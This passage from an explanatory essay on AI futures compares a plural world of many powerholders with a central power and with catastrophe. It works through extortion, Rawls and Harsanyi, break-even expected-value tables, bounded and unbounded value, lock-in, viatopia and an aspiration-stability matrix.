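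With more holders of power, rare values might gain champions, who could use AI to develop their views and persuade others. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity (2026)* reports a similar argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society benefits when some people explore unusual moral ideas, because a few of these ideas may be real advances even if most are mistaken.

But a powerholder doesn't have to hold a view to investigate it. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who would have AIs make the strongest case for every known set of values and invent millions more. If one person in 1,000 were a superreflector, 5,000 powerholders would almost certainly include one. Forethought guesses the rate is between one in 10 and one in 10,000, so it thinks having more than about 10,000 powerholders would add little to reflection. This assumes the other powerholders would listen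 to what a superreflector found, which is doubtful if they are as attached to their present values as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

### Threats and extortion

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by Bob's values than if Alice had never existed, whereas he could have refused an ordinary trade and been no worse off.

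Threats that people carry out could do damage out of proportion to the resources spent on them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. With a weight of 10, if people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things, the value of the future falls from 1 to 0.89, just short of near-best. If they spend 5%, it falls to 0.45. At about 9%, the bad cancels out all the good. If the same resources can produce more suffering than happiness, a smaller share would be enough to cancel it out.

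Successful extortion could do harm even if nobody ever carried out a threat. People with good values are probably less willing to threaten others, so they would tend to lose resources to people with worse values. In the auction model, rivals would in effect take galaxies from bodhisattvas without paying.

Threats are a reason to prefer one powerholder to several, because a sole ruler has nobody powerful to extort. They are a weaker reason to prefer a thousand powerholders to a million. One destroyer can ruin everything, but someone who tortures animals to carry out a threat can usually use only their own resources. If the same fraction of people make threats, they control about the same share of resources however many powerholders there are. However, a larger population may be harder to police. Forethought also points out that when people coordinate to fund something they all value, they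 become easier to threaten as a group with something they all hate.

One defence is to refuse every demand, so that no one gains by making threats. But Alice may not believe Bob's refusal until she has tested it, and she may carry out the threat to make her next one more credible. A law against extortion would protect him better if someone could enforce it against her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think powerholders might not agree on such a law, and that it might not last, since those who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose it. They admit that they have not studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that publishing their work would teach others how to make threats.

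## How to compare a plural future with utopia and catastrophe

Strong defences, secure property and trade between people with different values would make a plural future better, but it could still be worse than the alternatives. Judging that requires comparing whole futures. The steps below are in order because each choice affects the later ones.

1. Fix which worlds to compare, and over what time span.
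2. Choose whose standpoint counts: the average inhabitant's, the worst-off person's, or everyone's added together.
3. Describe the range of ways in which each world could turn out.
4. Weigh each outcome by its chance.
5. Ask what people could still change later.

### Which worlds, and for how long

A fair comparison treats each option as a gamble, because nobody can simply choose a utopia. People can support a central power, which might create a utopia, a tyranny or a dead planet. Or they can let AI spread, which might lead to a tolerable mess, a conquest or a dead planet. Delaying the most powerful AI may be a further option. The comparison also includes the risks on the way, so a nuclear war provoked by a bid for central power counts against that bid. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, points out that they tend to describe where people end up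 and skip the dangerous period before it.

Which future comes out better can depend on how many years are counted. Suppose life in a plural world is worth 0.6 a year for a century, after which there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that life goes on as before. Under a central power, life is duller and worth 0.3 a year for the first century, then 0.6 a year after that. After 100 years the expected totals are 60 for the plural world and 30 for the central power. After 200 years both are 90, and after 1,000 years the plural world has 330 and the central power 570. But someone who gives each year 2% less weight than the year before would prefer the plural world over any span, because all the years after the first century would together carry only about 13% of the total weight. MacAskill lists a wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could prevent humanity from achieving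 most of what it might.

### Whose standpoint counts

The table compares an invented plural world with an invented central power, scoring each person's life from 0 to 100.

| | Messy plural world | Strict central power |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| How they live | 90% at 70, 10% at 10 | Everyone at 50 |
| Average life | 64 | 50 |
| Worst life | 10 | 50 |
| Total, in billions | 320 | 500 |

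The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in a society. Such a judge would compare average welfare and choose the plural world. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be or how likely they were to be rich or poor. He thought they would try to make the worst position as good as possible, which here favours the central power. But Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over material gains, so his choosers would reject a central power that took away freedom of speech or conscience, even if it left nobody poor.

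Harsanyi replied that always guarding against the worst leads to absurd choices. Someone with a dull job in New York would have to refuse a wonderful one in Chicago, because the plane there might crash. Rawls answered that he meant the rule for choosing the basic institutions of a society, where people cannot estimate the chances and some outcomes are intolerable. The choice between a plural world and a central power fits that description well. But the worst possible outcomes of the two are about equally terrible, so comparing only those outcomes would give little reason to prefer one to the other.

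The central power has the higher total welfare in this example, but only because it has twice as many people. If the plural world had 20 billion people, its total would be 1,280. One practical advantage of using totals is that an empty world automatically scores zero. It has no average or worst-off inhabitant, so anyone who uses those standpoints has to decide separately how bad extinction is.

### A break-even case

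Let a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value count as 0 and a utopia as 1. Suppose a central power has a 20% chance of producing a utopia and otherwise produces nothing of value, so its expected value is 0.2. Suppose also that a plural world has a 50% chance of catastrophe and otherwise becomes a mess worth m, so its expected value is 0.5m. The plural world is then better if m is above 0.4.

These numbers and the variations in the table are only illustrations. In the second row, half of the surviving messes later become near-best futures, counted as 1 for simplicity. The remaining rows add a lasting tyranny that is worse than extinction.

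| Assumption | Central power | Plural world | When the plural world is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.20 | 0.5m | m above 0.4 |
| Half of surviving messes later become near-best | 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.25m | Any m from 0 up |
| Central power has a 10% chance of a tyranny worth −1 | 0.10 | 0.5m | m above 0.2 |
| The same, with a tyranny worth −2 | 0 | 0.5m | Any m above 0 |
| Both have a 10% chance of a tyranny worth −1 | 0.10 | 0.4m − 0.1 | m above 0.5 |

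The value of the plural world depends heavily on its chance of later improvement. If m is 0.01, the plural world is worth about 0.25 in the second row and 0.005 in the first. At that m, it beats the central power as long as at least 40% of the surviving messes turn into near-best futures. So a pluralist can agree that the mess would be nearly worthless compared with utopia and still prefer it to the central power, because it might later become much better.

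The second row favours the plural world, though, because it assumes that only the plural world can recover. Some failed central powers might also reform, or collapse and leave survivors who do better. If about 7% of those failures later became near-best futures, the central power would do as well as the plural world. Anyone who favours a plural world because it can recover therefore has to explain why a bad central power would be much less likely to do so.

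The risk of tyranny favours a plural world only if tyranny is less likely there. If both options are equally likely to end in tyranny, the plural world needs a higher m than in the basic case, because tyranny replaces some of the outcomes in which the world would have survived as a mess. Tyranny could arise in a plural world if somebody conquered it, or if cruel communities held a large share of its people.

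### A typical mess and an average one

In the basic case, m should be the average value of all the messes that might follow, not the value of the first one that comes to mind. If four in five messes would be worth 0.05 and one in five would be worth 0.9, the average is 0.22, so someone who pictured only the typical mess would undervalue the plural world more than fourfold.

Some writers leave out the futures between utopia and catastrophe. Bostrom suggested a rule called Maxipok, under which people who care equally about all times should concentrate on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that this exclusive focus would be justified if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless. It rejects that assumption, and a merely messy future is a natural counterexample. A reader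 commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, roughly accepted the two-outcome view but rejected the strong form of the rule because other rules of thumb might work better in practice.

If the picture were right, m would almost always be near 0 or near 1. People could then ignore how good life is in a messy future and estimate only how often each choice leads to a near-best one. Most of what pluralists and their critics argue about, from hospital hacks to unequal wages, would hardly affect the result.

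### Why people disagree about m

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. Many people would rate a messy but tolerable future far above 0.4 on this scale, because a 60% chance of extinction would horrify them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a gamble can be the more valuable prospect and still be wrong to take, for instance because nobody is entitled to take such risks with other people's lives.

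*No Easy Eutopia* argues that even wonderful futures may be worth very little compared with the best. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live almost as they please, at peace and with nature restored. This society could still be making a serious mistake without noticing. For example, people might own digital beings that could have lived much better lives, or might give those beings votes and unintentionally hand them control of society. People might also misjudge what makes a life go well. They might fill the universe with blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody, when knowledge and love matter too, or with rich and varied lives when only bliss matters.

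One mistake can do so much damage because value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Take six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is close to zero. If a future has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of such futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

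A mess that does moderately well at everything would score badly by this standard, since 0.6 on each of five factors gives a value of only 0.08. But a plural world has many communities, which can fail in different ways. If a thousand communities of equal size each drew their own five scores, the world as a whole would be worth about 0.03, the same as the expected value of a single society. However, about one community would probably score above 0.48, and others could learn from it or move there, whereas a single society that drew its scores once would have no other to copy. This advantage disappears for factors that communities share, such as the risk of a pandemic or the way they divide the resources of space.

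Multiplication may also exaggerate how much is lost when one factor is low. Many people would say that a free and happy society with little variety has lost something, but not nearly everything. Sums and products are both simplifications, and MacAskill and Moorhouse present theirs as a toy model.

### Whether value has a ceiling

People also disagree about how value grows with scale. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the world could be. In the most plausible version of this view, doubling the resources always doubles the value, if they are used equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on this version an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On a bounded view, additions count for less as total value approaches a ceiling, so one good solar system might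 already be worth a large part of the maximum.

A ceiling on value makes a messy future worth more only if it applies to what humanity itself adds and is low enough for people to get near it. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution would be so small that each additional galaxy would add about as much as the last. The result would then be almost the same as on an unbounded view.

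Even then, much depends on how good and bad things combine. The table uses a simple curve that values x star systems' worth of good at x ÷ (1 + x), so one star system's worth gets halfway to the upper limit. The third column values good and bad on separate curves, then subtracts the value of the bad from the value of the good. The fourth subtracts the bad from the good first, then applies the curve to the difference.

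| Future | Unbounded | Bounded, good and bad valued separately | Bounded, bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system, 1% of it bad | Almost 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10²² star systems, one of them bad | Almost 1 at most | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, 1% of them bad | 0.98 at most | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

The unbounded figures are upper limits because they assume that people put all the good star systems to the best possible use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses to be far better than nearly all others, so the real figures would usually be much lower.

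On the kind of view in the third column, one star system's worth of misery is enough to keep the whole future at half its possible value or less, however well everyone else lives. This is discouraging for pluralists, because in a world with millions of communities that nobody can overrule, somebody will very likely create that much misery. The fourth column avoids this result but has the odd implication that a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by good things elsewhere, would be worth nothing, and that adding one pleasant solar system would raise its value to half the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible.

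Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values they give. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With a third of one's confidence in each, the average is 0.53. If a mess were that good, which is optimistic, the plural world in the basic case would be worth 0.27 and would beat the central power. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the unbounded view should probably count for more, because more is at stake if it is true. That would lower m, the value of a mess.

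Their example also shows how views without a lower limit can dominate the comparison. On one of the bounded views, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. If that view is correct, an additional 1-in-50,000 chance of that future cancels the 0.20 that the central power is worth. Anyone who holds this view should largely ignore the value of a messy future and ask which choice is less likely to lead to suffering on a huge scale.

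### Whether variety is good in itself

If value depends partly on variety, m could be higher than most theories imply. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same size. In one, people live a vast range of excellent lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Most standard theories rank the second world higher because everybody in it is at least as happy, but MacAskill thinks this ranking is a mistake.

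He appeals to what people would want for themselves. Someone with an extremely long life would probably not choose to repeat the same perfect experience forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. A traditional test of impartiality is to imagine living through every life in the world, one after another. Someone who imagined this and cared about variety would prefer the varied world. He adds that the first creation of a great sculpture seems to matter more than its thousandth copy.

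He proposes that very similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of one kind of happiness are worth x ÷ (x + 10). A hundred units of a single kind are then worth 0.91, while ten kinds with ten units each are worth 5. Even with only six units of each kind, or 60% as much happiness in total, the ten kinds would be worth 3.75.

This would favour a plural future if many centres of power produced more kinds of life than one would. They might, but a central power could also protect or deliberately create variety, and competition could make independent communities more alike. By default, the draft treats suffering the same way, so the thousandth similar torment adds less harm than the first. MacAskill admits that some consequences for very bad worlds are hard to accept. A plural world might contain many different cruelties as well as many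 different joys, and on this view the variety of cruelties would make it worse.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole approach. It points out that MacAskill fitted his map of possible experiences to moral intuitions rather than independent facts, and compares this with the style of thinking that the philosopher Karl Popper attacked for much of his career. Fitting a theory to intuitions is common in ethics and has some value, but it is a reason not to rest a decision about the whole future on one such theory.

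### Lock-in and the value of waiting

The last step is to ask what people could still change. Once an arrangement is locked in, people can no longer change it, whether it is good or bad. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, but that people can influence what gets locked in, and when.

Being able to decide later has value, called option value. Suppose a central power is certainly worth 0.20, while a plural world is equally likely to be worth 0.30 or 0.10, depending on facts about defence that nobody yet knows. Choosing either today gives an expected 0.20. If people could wait until they knew the facts, they would choose the plural world if it was worth 0.30 and the central power otherwise, for an expected 0.25. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing everything in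 the meantime was less than 20%.

Concentrating control of AI and spreading it widely can both be irreversible. A ruler whom nobody can overrule may never step down, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Restricting AI seems more cautious because it can still be released later, but that requires someone with the power to release it to remain willing, and people who gain power from exclusive access may not be.

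A plural world could also become locked in without a ruler. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed most of it first could outgrow everyone else without attacking them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests restricting such claims until people have agreed on how to divide the resources of space. It also recommends laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Countries outside the United States joined Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, partly because its initial agreements were temporary.

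An expiry date would make a central power much less frightening. In the break-even case, it would raise the chance that a failed central power later recovers. However, Intelsat's members were independent states that could have left. A central power with a monopoly of force could ignore its own expiry date. The promise would be believable only if somebody else could enforce it, which would mean leaving power at least partly divided.

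### Whether a plural world would be a viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It compares a viatopia to higher ground, which lost travellers should head for even if they don't yet know where they ought to go. The idea is meant to avoid two errors. One is designing a utopia, because people who do this are usually wrong about what is good, as their descendants can see. The other is only solving urgent problems one at a time, which leaves people no way to choose between, say, curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser.

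Rawls wrote of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals. Forethought extends the idea to whole societies. Its provisional list of societal primary goods includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

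A plural world would do well in some ways. No single set of values would dominate, people could try many ways of living, and trade would probably flourish. But a world with a 50% chance of catastrophe is not a viatopia, and neither is one in which wars keep breaking out. A plural world's stability would depend on strong defences, and perhaps on a few enforceable common rules.

Even a safe plural world might be bad at choosing its future. Many futures could remain possible only because nobody could steer towards any of them. This matters for the second row of the break-even table, where half of the surviving messes become near-best. Pluralists need some process that would bring this about, such as successful communities attracting members from worse ones, or the trades that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. Most random changes would probably not lead to a near-best future, because so few futures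 are that good.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that liberal pluralists may treat freedom and the right to leave as permanent commitments, while supporters of a viatopia treat open options as a stage on the way to something better. If everyone freely came to share the same values, neither side would have to object. But if some people never did, a pluralist would let them live by their own values for ever, even if that made the future less valuable overall.

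### Objections to a single scale

All this arithmetic assumes that any two futures can be ranked, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge is a substantial assumption. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. Her best-known argument uses small improvements. Suppose someone thinks neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other. If the two were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would beat Michelangelo. Many people would deny that he would, so the two were not equal in the first place.

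A free but dangerous plural world and a safe but restrictive central power might be on a par in the same way. A small improvement to either, such as one more public holiday, would hardly settle the choice. In the third sense of "messy", no common standard ranks such worlds. This is a stronger claim than parity, because things on a par can still be compared.

Parity would replace a single value of m with a range. If any value between 0.2 and 0.6 were reasonable, the plural world in the basic case would be worth between 0.1 and 0.3, and a central power worth 0.20 would be neither better nor worse. But if half the surviving messes later become near-best, the plural world is worth between 0.30 and 0.40, which is better than the central power across the whole range. Parity therefore prevents us from ranking options that are close in value, but not those that are far apart. A tolerable mess is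 certainly better than a world of torture, just as Mozart was certainly more creative than a hopeless painter.

In arguing for his framework of voluntary communities, Nozick lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Gandhi, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. If not, a utopia with a single way of life cannot be worth 1, the top of the scale, to everybody. Suppose three people each rate their own ideal society at 1 and the other two people's ideals at 0.3. A world with only one of those societies has an average value of 0.53, while a world with all three, and free movement between them, is worth 1.

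So the best feasible future may contain many societies, and it is misleading to treat "a plural world" and "utopia" as opposites. But Nozick's point does not rule out a common scale, because each life in the example is still scored by the preferences of the person living it. His point also allows for a central authority, as his own framework does.

People also tend to compare an imagined utopia with a realistic mess. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to policy, which compares an ideal with an existing, imperfect arrangement when the real choice is between imperfect arrangements. Descriptions of a plural world usually include hackers, cheats and failed states, while descriptions of a benevolent central power often leave out corrupt officials, stolen passwords and the ruler's successor. If a central utopia needs well-aligned AI, a decent first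 ruler, sound values and safe successions, and each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of getting all four is only 24%.

Pluralists can make the opposite mistake by comparing the worst dictatorships with a plural world in which defences work and neighbours trade peacefully. A comparison is fairer if it describes both worlds in the same detail and allows each the same kinds of human failure. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a reason to distrust any picture of utopia. People often believe that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, but once they have it, they get used to it and want something else. Imagined societies may seem close to ideal for the same reason.

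### The aspiration–stability matrix

Some of these difficulties come from forcing everything into one number. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead propose a chart with two dimensions, stability and aspiration. Stability is a society's ability to hold together: whether power is balanced, its main actors can check one another, and it can absorb shocks. Aspiration is whether the society is worth holding together: whether people are free to act, benefits spread widely, experiments flourish, and people trust one another.

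| | Low aspiration | High aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | "Surviving not Thriving": orderly, but with concentrated power and little opportunity | "High Potential": broad opportunity and balanced power |
| Low stability | "Fragile Collapse": severe shocks, little trust and little opportunity | "Creative Chaos": many ideas and much freedom, with a risk of collapse |

The chart is useful because it shows that a world can be safe and still not worth having, and because it gives each kind of society a direction in which to improve. A society in creative chaos needs more stable institutions, while an orderly but stifled one needs more room for initiative. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also suggest indicators that researchers could measure now. Indicators of aspiration include public trust, the rate at which people start companies, and how widely computing power is spread. Those for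 stability include market concentration and how violently a society reacts to shocks.

The chart is much less useful for choosing between a plural world and a central power. Most people would agree that high potential is best and collapse is worst. They disagree about whether a stifling order is better than a creative chaos, and the chart doesn't show which is. Someone could give the orderly society 0.9 for stability and 0.2 for aspiration, give the chaotic one 0.3 and 0.7, and multiply each pair to get 0.18 and 0.21. But this brings back a single scale and all the disputes about how to set the numbers.

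The definition of stability causes a further problem. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that a stable society shares power instead of concentrating it, yet they place an orderly society with concentrated power in the "high stability" row. If stability means balanced power, a central power is unstable by definition, however long it lasts. If it means lasting through shocks, a harsh central power might score very highly. Scoring durability and the balance of power separately would avoid this confusion and allow the relationship between them to be settled by evidence rather than by definition.

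The chart also doesn't distinguish reversible outcomes from irreversible ones, so a recession and an extinction would both appear as a fall in stability. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues designed the chart for liberal democracies with market economies, where governments can usually correct their mistakes, and say that other political systems need a separate inquiry.

Within those limits, the comparison could help people work out what they can still change. A government could track durability, the balance of power and aspiration every year, and decide in advance what levels would prompt it to act. It would have to choose the measures carefully. For instance, if it measured aspiration by the number of start-ups and AI systems founded most new companies, the measure could rise sharply while people's share of income fell and they had less and less to aspire to.
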